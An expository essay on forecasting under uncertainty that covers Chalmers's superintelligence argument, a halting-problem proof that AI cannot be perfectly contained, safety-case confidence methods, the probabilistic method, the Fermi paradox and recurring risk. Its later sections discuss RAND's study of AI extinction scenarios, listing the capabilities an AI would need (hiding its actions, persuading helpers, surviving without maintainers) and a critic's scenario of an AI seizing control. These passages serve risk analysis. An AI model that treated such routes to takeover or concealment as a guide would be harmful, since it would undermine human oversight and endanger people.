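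The hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of X if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are rarely available, but think rough ones are enough to show when a figure is too extreme to believe. A second argument can help more than a better estimate. If two arguments each make X certain, each has a 0.1 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, then the probability that both are flawed is 0.01. If X still has a probability of 0.2 when both are flawed, its overall probability rises from 0.92 with one argument to 0.992 with two. But two arguments that share a theory can fail together, in which case the second adds little.

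### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

Two well-known arguments about artificial intelligence have the form of proofs. The philosopher David Chalmers presented one of them in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In outline:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, then, absent defeaters, there will be AI more intelligent than humans soon after.
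3. If there is AI more intelligent than humans, then, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence, or AI far beyond any human, soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long.

The argument is valid. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further intelligent systems, and his examples included disasters, a lack of inclination and deliberate prevention.

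Like the premises, the conclusion is claimed only on the condition that no defeater arises, so it is not yet a forecast. To get one, a forecaster also needs a probability that no defeater will arise. Suppose it is 0.6, and suppose each of the three premises has a probability of 0.9 if no defeater arises. By Adams's theorem, the conclusion then has a probability of at least 0.7 in that case, and superintelligence has an overall probability of at least 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecaster who gave the premises the same probabilities but thought defeaters very unlikely would get a lower bound close to 0.7.

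The clause could also make the argument trivial. If "defeater" meant anything that prevents superintelligence, the premises would be hard to deny, but the conclusion would only be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers avoids this by specifying what kinds of thing count as defeaters. This works only if nobody adds new kinds whenever a premise looks doubtful. For instance, if AI research became so difficult that progress stopped, some people would call this a defeater and others would say that one of the premises was false. Either way, a forecaster has to lower the probability of superintelligence to account for it.

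The best defense of the clause is that leaving out defeaters makes Chalmers's argument useful. People who are deciding whether to prevent superintelligence need to know what will happen if they do nothing, which they cannot learn from a forecast that already includes their own intervention. The argument also requires anyone who rejects its conclusion to say which premise they reject or which defeater they expect. This defense works for deliberate prevention but not for a war or a pandemic, which nobody chooses in order to influence AI and which belongs in any forecast of whether superintelligence will arrive.

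### The proof that no program can check every program

The other argument is a theorem about computers. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop when it runs on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. The paper extends this result to the question of whether a program will cause harm.

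The proof starts from the assumption that there is a procedure, Harm, which takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, we can build a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can harm nobody, and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T stops. Since this would work for every T, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

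To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform some operation that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute a perfect containment strategy, one that blocks the machine when it would do harm and otherwise lets it run.

The theorem is correct, but it shows only that every checking procedure fails on some program, not that some program defeats every checking procedure. For any single program and input, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a procedure that gives the right answer, though this doesn't help someone who doesn't know which. An engineer wants a proof that a particular system is safe, and the theorem does not rule that out. Any consistent, standard set of axioms leaves some individual cases undecided,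 but the theorem gives no reason to think that a given AI system is one of them.

Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check, rather than accept whatever program they are given, and they can use a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe. Such a checker does not conflict with the theorem because it will reject many harmless programs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that engineers can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

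Alfonseca and colleagues' own example now shows how a problem can be undecidable in general but solvable in particular cases. A busy beaver is a program of a given size, for a very simple kind of computer, that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that the busy beaver for machines with five working states was still unknown, because about forty machines had resisted analysis. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case and checked the proof with a proof assistant. The proof confirmed that the record holder Alfonseca and colleagues had mentioned, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the champion, but the general problem remains undecidable.

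Alfonseca and colleagues address the objection that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program. They agree that this works in safety-critical uses such as train scheduling, but argue that the restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. People would want it to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and for that it would need powerful sensors, a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. A machine able to write and run new programs might also produce ones that its designers never had a chance to restrict, which strengthens their argument.

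This is a good reason to expect verification to be difficult, but that expectation is a judgment about engineering that the theorem does not establish. A general programming language is not an obstacle by itself, since people can write a tic-tac-toe program in one and still verify it. Designers could also let a machine run only those new programs that come with a proof of safety, though how much usefulness they would lose is an open question. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who distinguishes between calling something "impossible" because it has been proved so from stated axioms and calling it that because the speaker sees no way to do it. The theorem is impossibility in the first sense, while the claim that no useful superintelligence could be verifiably safe is closer to the second.

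Even if nobody could verify a particular system, it would not necessarily cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident in practice that none of them will start a nuclear war. They add, fairly, that the same confidence may not be reasonable for a superintelligence. But without a proof of safety, the probability of harm could still be large or small, and only further evidence can show which. Yampolskiy, who considers an AI catastrophe all but certain, argues that AI can at best be "safer" and never 100% safe. If he is right, the probability of harm is positive, but concluding that harm is certain would take the same invalid step as before.

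### How engineers combine doubts

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants routinely deal with uncertain premises. Testing alone cannot give them enough confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that software in a commercial aircraft should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for the same time again. They would therefore have to test it for around a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

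The rest of the confidence comes from a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Its main claim, such as "this system is safe to operate", should follow from a set of subclaims, which rest on test results, analyses and assumptions. Each step can also have a side-claim, which states why the subclaims are enough. If each subclaim deals with one hazard, for example, the side-claim is that engineers have identified every hazard. Because the safety case states this explicitly, someone has to defend it.

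In their Assurance 2.0 method, Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to judge whether the argument is sound before they calculate anything. They cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who changed details in the examples given for twelve published methods of calculating confidence in safety cases and found that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods were meant to both measure confidence in an argument and make up for gaps in its logic.

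They originally offered two rules for the calculation. One, called the "sum of doubts", is the inequality in Adams's theorem. The other multiplies the confidences, as if the subclaims were independent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both rules on an argument that a new AI system would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They worked through one small part, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This required detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five, and shutting the system down within one more.

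With illustrative probabilities, the confidence in those three steps came to 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. The doubts add up to more than one, so the sum of doubts guarantees no minimum probability for the conclusion, while the product gives about 0.22. Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, to reach 0.95, each of the fragment's seven components, counting side-claims, would need a probability of about 0.993 by either rule. They doubt that anyone could achieve this for claims about how people and institutions will respond to a new kind of attack, and the fragment is only a small part of the full argument. They describe both rules as assuming independence, but the sum of doubts does not need that assumption, which is its main advantage.

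Bloomfield and Rushby point out that under both rules, deleting a branch of the argument and all its evidence raises the calculated confidence, because there are fewer doubts to add. But leaving out the section on engine fires, for example, should not make anyone more confident in an aircraft. Unless the deleted branch was redundant, the shorter argument no longer implies its conclusion, so the calculation no longer applies. An honest assessor would then have to lower her confidence in the side-claim that the remaining subclaims are enough to establish the conclusion.

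In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. Their new method depends on how the subclaims support the claim. Sometimes the claim needs all of them, sometimes each deals with a different situation, and sometimes each is a separate line of evidence for the same thing. The table shows the results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

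| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.612 |
| All needed, each building on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, using conditional probabilities | 0.761 |
| Each covers a different situation, all equally likely | Average | 0.85 |
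| Each covers a different situation, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Separate lines of evidence that overlap completely | Largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Separate lines of evidence that fail independently | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three numbers can leave a doubt of 0.45 or of 0.003, so an assessor must be able to say which row applies. The higher figures are easy to misuse. A claim that depends on all three subclaims cannot have a probability above 0.8 unless it could also be true for some other reason. The averages are correct if exactly one of the situations will arise and nobody knows which. But an aircraft that will meet all three hazards during its working life needs to survive each of them, so an average would overstate its safety.

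The figure of 0.997 holds only if each line of evidence is good enough alone and their failures are independent. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing and a separate analysis of the code both show that a piece of software has no unreachable instructions. If engineers are 95% confident in the tests and 90% confident in the analysis, their doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, which gives 99.5% confidence. But if they are only 90% confident that the two methods are independent and adequate, their overall confidence drops to about 89.5%, slightly less than for the analysis alone.

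Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the AI example. Each of its three steps depends on the one before, since nobody can respond to an undetected attack. Barrett and colleagues had already estimated their confidence in each step given the earlier ones, so they were right to multiply the estimates. Better methods still give about 0.22, because the argument needs all three steps to work.

Barrett and colleagues found a deeper difficulty in the same fragment. The argument relies on monitoring because nobody can test an AI system for kinds of attack nobody has thought of. If the monitoring is in some doubt, the engineers have to assess the resulting risk, which requires knowing how likely and how harmful the unknown attacks are.

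Engineers disagree about what to do with numbers that depend on judgments like these. Bloomfield and Rushby use them mainly to compare arguments and find their weak points, and wrote in 2024 that the absolute values "carry little significance". In *Certus* (2025), Diemert and Weber propose that assessors describe their confidence in vague but meaningful words, which a formal language combines by rules anyone can inspect. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) lists the question of whether to trust the assessed level of confidence among the obstacles practitioners reported. Ord and colleagues had already noted that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would take a further argument, which could also be flawed.

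## When does a positive probability prove that something exists?

If an object drawn at random from a collection has a positive probability of having some property, then at least one object in the collection has that property. If none did, the probability would be zero. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős developed the technique based on this reasoning, called the probabilistic method, from the late 1940s.

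### Coloring the lines between six points

Suppose we join every pair of six points with a line, making 15 lines, and toss a coin to color each one red or blue. We want to know whether there is a coloring in which no four points are joined entirely by lines of one color. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 colorings, too many to check by hand.

Six points contain 15 groups of four, and each group has six lines between its points. If each line is independently colored red or blue with equal probability, all six lines in a group are red with probability (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. The same is true for blue, so a group is one-colored with probability 1/32. The expected number of one-colored groups, averaged over all the colorings, is therefore 15 × 1/32 = 15/32. Many groups share lines and so are not independent, but averages add even for dependent events. If every coloring had a one-colored group, the average would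 be at least one. Since it is less than one, some coloring has none.

The same proof works by counting colorings instead of using probability. A particular group of four is one-colored in 2 × 2⁹ = 1,024 colorings, because its lines can be all red or all blue and the other nine lines can be either color. There are 15 groups, so at most 15,360 colorings contain a one-colored group, and at least 17,408 contain none. One of these is easy to find by splitting the points into two sets of three, coloring the lines within each set red, and coloring the lines between the sets blue. Any four points include two from the same set, joined by a red line, and two from different sets, joined by a blue one.

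The method is more useful when examples are hard to find. Suppose each of the 4,950 lines joining 100 points is given one of two colors by a fair coin flip. The points contain about 17.3 trillion groups of ten, and the lines within any one group all have the same color with probability 1/2⁴⁴. The expected number of one-colored groups is about 0.98. Because this is less than 1, some coloring has no one-colored groups, but the proof doesn't produce such a coloring. Erdős published the general result in 1947, and for decades afterwards nobody found a rule for writing down colorings that do as well when the groups are large.

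If the expected number is one or more, the argument proves nothing. Six points contain 20 groups of three, each one-colored with probability 1/4, so the expected number is five. In this case, every coloring contains at least one such group. Five lines meet at any point, so at least three of them have the same color, say red. If a red line joins any two of the points at the other ends of these three lines, there is a red triangle. If not, those three points form a blue triangle.

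### Possible futures and existing things

The method also works for events that people might want to forecast. Cut the Knot's *Probabilistic Method* repeats an example by Noga Alon and Michael Krivelevich about a basketball tournament in which every team plays every other team once. The organizers give prizes to a few teams and will be embarrassed if a team without a prize has beaten all the prizewinners.

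Suppose 21 teams all play each other once, a coin toss decides each game, and the organizers then give prizes to two teams. Call a pair of teams safe if no other team beat both of them. For any given pair, each of the other 19 teams has a 3/4 chance of failing to beat both, so the pair is safe with probability (3/4)¹⁹, or about 0.0042. There are 210 possible pairs, so the expected number of safe pairs is about 0.89. This is less than one, so there is at least one set of results with no safe pairs, in which another team beat both prizewinners whichever two the organizers choose.

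The organizers cannot conclude that next season's results will embarrass them. The proof shows that an embarrassing set of results exists among all the possible sets, but the season will produce only one set, which may be a different one. If coin tosses decided the games, the organizers would have at least a 0.11 probability of having no safe choice, and they could plan for that.

Forecasters who infer certainty from a positive probability make the same mistake. If an outcome has a positive probability, it happens in some possible future, but only one possible future will occur. David Lewis held that all possible worlds are equally real. Even if he was right, a forecaster would still have to find out which world is ours.

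The method gives information about the actual world when everything in the collection exists. Suppose a city has 40 bridges and an engineer picks one at random. If the probability of picking a cracked bridge is positive, the city has a cracked bridge. This follows only if "probability" means the share of the bridges that are cracked. An engineer who has not inspected any of them might give the bridge she picks a 0.05 probability of being cracked because she is unsure about the quality of the steel. That number describes her uncertainty, and all 40 bridges could still be sound.

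### The Lovász local lemma

Positive probabilities for separate conditions can sometimes show that the conditions can all hold at once, but only when combined with information about how the conditions depend on one another. The best-known result of this kind is the local lemma, which Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975.

Suppose a company wants to divide its staff into two teams so that every ten-person committee has members from both. If a coin toss assigns each person to a team, a given committee is entirely on one team with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512. With at most 511 committees, the expected number of unmixed committees is below one, so at least one division has none. According to Cut the Knot, Erdős proved the general version in 1963.

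With more committees, there may be no suitable division. If the company has 19 employees and every group of ten is a committee, one of the teams must have at least ten members and so contain an entire committee. The 92,378 committees therefore cannot all be mixed, even though each has a 511/512 probability of being mixed.

The local lemma deals with large numbers of committees by limiting how much they overlap. Suppose that

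- each unwanted event has a probability of at most p;
- each is independent of all the others except at most d of them, so that even knowing how all the rest turned out would not change its probability;
- e × p × (d + 1) is at most 1, where e is the constant 2.718….

Then, with positive probability, none of the unwanted events occurs. For the committees, p is 1/512, and the last requirement holds for any d up to 187. So a suitable division exists even for a company with a million committees of ten, if no committee shares members with more than 187 others. In the company with 19 employees, any two committees overlap, so the lemma does not apply.

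The lemma validly takes us from the probabilities of single conditions to the possibility of all of them together, but only when the probabilities of failure are low and dependence is limited. It would not apply to the metro line from the earlier sections, whose tunnel has a 0.3 probability of failing. With p = 0.3, the lemma requires each condition to be independent of all the others, and a forecaster who knew that they were could just multiply the probabilities.

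The lemma also shows only that the joint probability is positive. If the million committees had no members in common, a random division would mix all of them with probability about 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. A suitable division certainly exists, but a single random division would almost certainly fail.

Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos later found a quick way to reach a suitable division. The company starts with a random division and, whenever a committee is unmixed, tosses the coins again for its ten members. Under the lemma's conditions, with d = 187, a million committees need at most about 5,350 of these repairs on average. The method helps people who are trying to bring about an outcome and can redo the parts that went wrong, as a city might with a rejected permit, but it doesn't help a forecaster who sees only one draw.

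### So many planets

The large number of planets doesn't by itself prove that any besides Earth has life, though people often argue that it does. Their argument looks more like Erdős's method than a forecast does, because the planets all exist. If a positive share of the other planets have life, then there is life elsewhere, but as with the uninspected bridges, nobody knows that share. Someone's positive degree of belief that a given planet has life doesn't show that the share is positive.

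A better version of the argument relies on the number of planets. If each of N planets develops life independently with the same probability p, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose there are N = 100 billion planets, each with an independent probability p of having life. If p is one in a billion, the expected number of planets with life is 100, and the probability that there are none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If p is one in 100 billion, the expected number is one and the probability of none is about 0.37. If p is one in 10 trillion, the probability of none is 0.99. So a large N makes life elsewhere practically certain only if p is many times larger than 1/N. The same calculation applies to a risk that recurs every year.

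The calculation goes wrong when p is unknown. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in 10 trillion. The probability of life elsewhere is practically 1 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second, so overall it is about 0.505. If she instead put the average value of p into the formula, she would expect 50 planets with life and calculate the probability of none as about 2 × 10⁻²².

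Using the average p treats the planets as independent, but they are not independent for someone who doesn't know p, because they all share it. If life needs some extremely unlikely chemical step, it needs that step on every planet, so discovering life on one planet would raise the probability of life on the others. Because (1 − p)ᴺ is a convex function of p when N is two or more, its average over the possible values of p is never less than its value at the average p. Using the average therefore makes an empty galaxy look less likely than it is, unless p is known exactly.

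The value of p is so uncertain partly because nobody knows how many conditions life or intelligence requires. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, bases a starting distribution for p on this uncertainty. If intelligence requires k steps, each with a probability of 0.1 given the ones before, then p is 10⁻ᵏ. We would then expect 100 billion suitable planets to produce ten cases of intelligence if there are ten steps, but only a billionth of a case if there are twenty. Lacki's distribution allows for values of p from 1 down to 10 to the power of −10¹²².

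### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" He was puzzled that a galaxy with so many stars showed no sign of other civilizations. Estimates of how many civilizations there should be usually use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fractions of those that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Most people who use it put in a single best guess for each factor.

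In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each uncertain factor. In their toy example, the probability of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2, independently of the others. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 expected civilizations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ probability that there are none. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

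Both calculations average 100 civilizations. But random draws often combine several low factors, and a few draws with high factors account for much of the average. In half of the draws, the expected number of civilizations is below about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied this to the Drake equation in two ways, first by randomly recombining the published estimates of each factor, and then by using their own assessment of the scientific uncertainty. They counted us as alone in the galaxy if the expected number of detectable civilizations per galaxy was below one, and alone in the observable universe if it was below 10⁻¹⁰. Finally, they updated their own figures to account for the lack of any sign of other civilizations.

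| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own assessment | 52% | 38% |
| Their own, after finding nobody at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their own, if no civilization has spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

In Sandberg and colleagues' own assessment, the average number of civilizations per galaxy is 27 million, while the median is 0.32. A person could therefore correctly expect millions of civilizations on average and still think it more likely than not that there are no others in our galaxy. They add that their result means only that we should not be surprised to see no sign of other civilizations, not that we are alone.

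The weak point is the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life originates a distribution with a median of one origin per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They chose this width because so little is known about the chemistry, and based it partly on an analogy with how long a protein would take to fold by random search. The fraction of planets with life cannot exceed one but can be arbitrarily small, so a wider spread around that median mostly adds very low values.

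The figures for the observable universe depend almost entirely on this choice. If the fraction is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.01 and 1, and the rest of the paper's model stays the same, the expected number of civilizations per galaxy is always at least 10⁻⁷. By the paper's criterion, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe then drops from 38% to zero. Reducing the standard deviation in the original model from 50 orders of magnitude to 10 instead lowers that probability to roughly 10%.

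The result for our galaxy is more robust. Even with the fraction between 0.01 and 1, the probability that we are alone in it is about 20%, about the same as in the toy example and far too high for an empty galaxy to be a paradox. Nobody has evidence that life begins on at least one in a hundred suitable planets. Sandberg and colleagues therefore make a good case that the number of stars alone doesn't justify confidence, but their 38% depends more on the width they chose than on evidence about the universe.

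Life on Earth provides some evidence about this fraction. Life appeared early in Earth's history, which suggests that it starts easily, but this evidence is weaker than it might seem because, if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers will exist only on planets where life started early. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) reports on a paper in which the astronomer David Kipping accounts for this and finds that the early start still favors a fast origin of life over a slow one by a factor of at least three. Someone who began with even odds should then give a fast origin a probability of at least 0.75, which leaves up to a one in four chance that life starts slowly.

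### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Some arguments about catastrophes are also about whether a scenario exists in which the catastrophe happens. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". The team asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

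A single good scenario would refute this hypothesis, so the team looked for one in three areas.

The team concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. People are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

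**Engineered diseases.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the RAND team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal. AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

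Deliberate heating of the planet could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, whereas ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places. Some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could be enough. According to The Sociable, the report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

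The team also identified four things AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it were gone. The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. They thought it plausible that someone could create AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Overall, Vermeer judges that extinction would be very hard to bring about but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. He opposes halting AI development on that basis and recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

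If the four capabilities are necessary, the probability that AI causes extinction is no higher than the probability that some AI has all four. The study does not estimate that probability, and Vermeer says his team doubted the value of such estimates for policy. The four capabilities are also not sufficient for extinction, since an AI with all of them could still fail to reach the last isolated communities.

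Whether these conditions are necessary is open to dispute. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND examined, or kill everyone at once. It notes that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

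The objection weakens the claim that extinction is very hard in general. RAND calculated how difficult it would be to kill everyone who could still resist or hide. An AI already in control would have an easier task, and it would have time to replace its human maintainers before harming them. But it would still need the objective, physical control and a way to operate without people, so the objection weakens RAND's account of the difficulty more than its list of capabilities. The objective is the most doubtful requirement on that list. RAND argued that nobody could produce enough greenhouse gas by accident, since the producer would have to hide it from inspectors. That argument is convincing for greenhouse gas, but an AI in control might destroy what people need to live while pursuing some other goal.

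According to RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, methods can also be combined. A pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centers. Three methods that each fall short could therefore succeed together, so ruling out each one separately would not rule out the combination.

### What a describable scenario shows

A coherent scenario that breaks no physical law shows that an outcome is possible, but not how probable it is. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could kill all or almost all humans. It presents these events as possibilities people can work to avoid, not as inevitable, which is the right claim for a collection of scenarios. The Observatory's essay ends by saying that AI "may well" cause extinction, and that claim also requires evidence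 about how likely the scenarios are.

The details of a scenario, such as hiding the gas factories from inspectors, limit the probability of that scenario but not of extinction, which could happen in other ways. To estimate the probability of extinction, a forecaster has to add the probabilities of all the known routes, counting any overlap only once, and allow for routes that nobody has described.

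Failing to find a scenario is also evidence that none exists, and this evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to find one if it existed. Suppose a team starts with a 0.5 probability that a workable route to extinction exists, and has a 0.8 chance of finding it if it does. If the team finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. With a 0.2 chance of finding it, the probability falls only to about 0.44. RAND's negative finding about nuclear weapons is closer to the first case, because the team knew roughly how many warheads there are and what they can do. Its failure to identify other methods is closer to the second, because an AI much more capable than the team might find methods that the team could not.

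## Does a small chance become a certainty if it is repeated for long enough?

If enough planets each have a small chance of life, life elsewhere can be practically certain. A small yearly chance of disaster can also add up, and some people have concluded that nuclear war, or a catastrophe caused by AI, is inevitable. Whether they are right depends on how the yearly chance changes over time.

The hazard of an event in a given year is the probability that it happens in that year if it has not happened before. Suppose the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, all below one. The first year passes without the event with probability 1 − h₁. If it does, the second year passes without the event with probability 1 − h₂. Multiplying these probabilities for n years gives the chance that the event stays away the whole time, so

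P(at least one occurrence in n years) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

This calculation does not require the years to be independent, because each year's hazard is the probability of the event given that it did not happen in any earlier year. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the probability that the event happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century and over 99.99% over a millennium.

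When the hazards change from year to year, the probability of at least one occurrence tends to one if and only if the hazards add up to infinity. One half of the proof uses the fact that 1 − h is never greater than e⁻ʰ, so the probability of n uneventful years is at most e raised to minus the sum of their hazards. This bound shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit.

For the other half, suppose the hazards have a finite sum. After some year, the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2, so from then on the event has less than an even chance of ever happening. Only finitely many years come before that point, and each has a positive probability of passing without the event, so the probability that they all do is also positive. The event may therefore never happen, even in endless time.

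For example, suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 2% of itself each year, to 0.98%, then 0.9604%, and so on. The hazards add up to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the probability that the event ever happens is about 39%. If the hazard falls too slowly or levels off above zero, the event is still certain to happen eventually.

| Yearly hazard | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | In endless time |
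|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | Over 99.99% | Probability one |
| 0.1%, constant | 10% | 63% | Probability one |
| 1%, falling by 2% of itself each year | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| 1%, falling by 2% of itself at first, but with each reduction 2% smaller than the last | 44% | 98% | Probability one |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 7% | Probability one |

In the fourth row, the reductions shrink toward zero and the hazard levels off at about 0.37%, so the event eventually happens. In the last row, the hazard approaches zero, but the event still has probability one because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has an infinite sum. The event takes roughly 10³⁰ years to become more likely than not.

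### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Mathematicians usually prove results of this kind with two lemmas named after Émile Borel and Francesco Cantelli. Both concern an endless list of events, such as an alarm ringing on the first day, on the second day, and so on. According to the first lemma, if the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, with probability one only finitely many events happen. According to the second, if the events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, with probability one infinitely many happen.

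The second lemma can fail without independence. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin once and, depending on the result, wires an alarm to ring every day or never. The alarm has a 1/2 probability of ringing on any given day, and these probabilities add up to infinity, but there is a 1/2 probability that it never rings. The rule about hazards gives the right answer. The hazard on the first day is 1/2, and if the alarm stays silent that day, the hazard is zero on every later day. A forecaster who estimates the chance of war in a single year and then applies it to every future year assumes that no shared factor, like this coin toss, affects all the years.

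### When repetition is not enough

A forecaster is seldom sure what the yearly hazard is. Suppose she gives a 0.2 probability to a hazard of zero, perhaps because she thinks nuclear deterrence may be unable to fail, and a 0.8 probability to a hazard of 1%. Her probability that war ever happens then cannot exceed 0.8, however many years she considers. Her estimate of the chance of war in the next year starts at 0.8%. It would fall to about 0.6% after a peaceful century and about 0.0002% after a peaceful millennium, because a long peace is evidence that the hazard is zero.

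Few people believe the hazard of war is exactly zero. But a hazard of one in a billion has practically the same effect over any period people plan for, so the 80% cap would hold for a very long time, even if not forever.

Two conditions can also recur forever without coinciding. Suppose a missile can launch by accident only if a sensor gives a false alarm while the officer on duty is asleep. If the base uses the faulty sensor only on even days, and the only officer who falls asleep on duty works only on odd days, both conditions will keep recurring but the missile will never launch by accident. If instead each condition has a 1% chance of holding on any given day, independently of the other condition and of all other days, the chance that both hold on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and they first coincide after about 27 years on average. The forecaster therefore needs the hazard of the conditions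 holding together, not just evidence that each will recur.

The available time may also be too short. A monkey will type the complete works of Shakespeare with probability one if it presses keys at random forever. If its keystrokes are divided into blocks as long as the complete works, each block has the same tiny but positive probability of matching, independently of the others. The second Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability one, infinitely many blocks match.

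In 2024 the mathematicians Stephen Woodcock and Jay Falletta calculated what 200,000 chimpanzees could type if each pressed one of 30 keys at random every second until the end of the universe, which they put at 10¹⁰⁰ years from now. A single chimpanzee would have about a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in its lifetime, but the whole group would have practically no chance of producing Shakespeare's works. Together the chimpanzees would press about 6 × 10¹¹² keys, but there are about 10¹¹⁸ different strings of 80 characters, so any particular string of that length would have only about a four in a million chance of ever appearing.

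### Is nuclear war inevitable?

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told scientists that they faced a choice between a risk and a certainty. The risk was to accept limits on nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them. The certainty was that, without an agreement, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years, and within ten years "some of those bombs are going off". Snow expected explosions "through accident, or folly, or madness", and only if there was no agreement on tests; he did not say that nuclear war was certain.

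Snow argued from statistics that if enough states make enough weapons, some will blow up. But repeated chances make an explosion nearly certain within ten years only if the chance of one each year is high. It would have to be about 37% a year to reach 99% in a decade, and Snow gave no reason to think it was anywhere near that.

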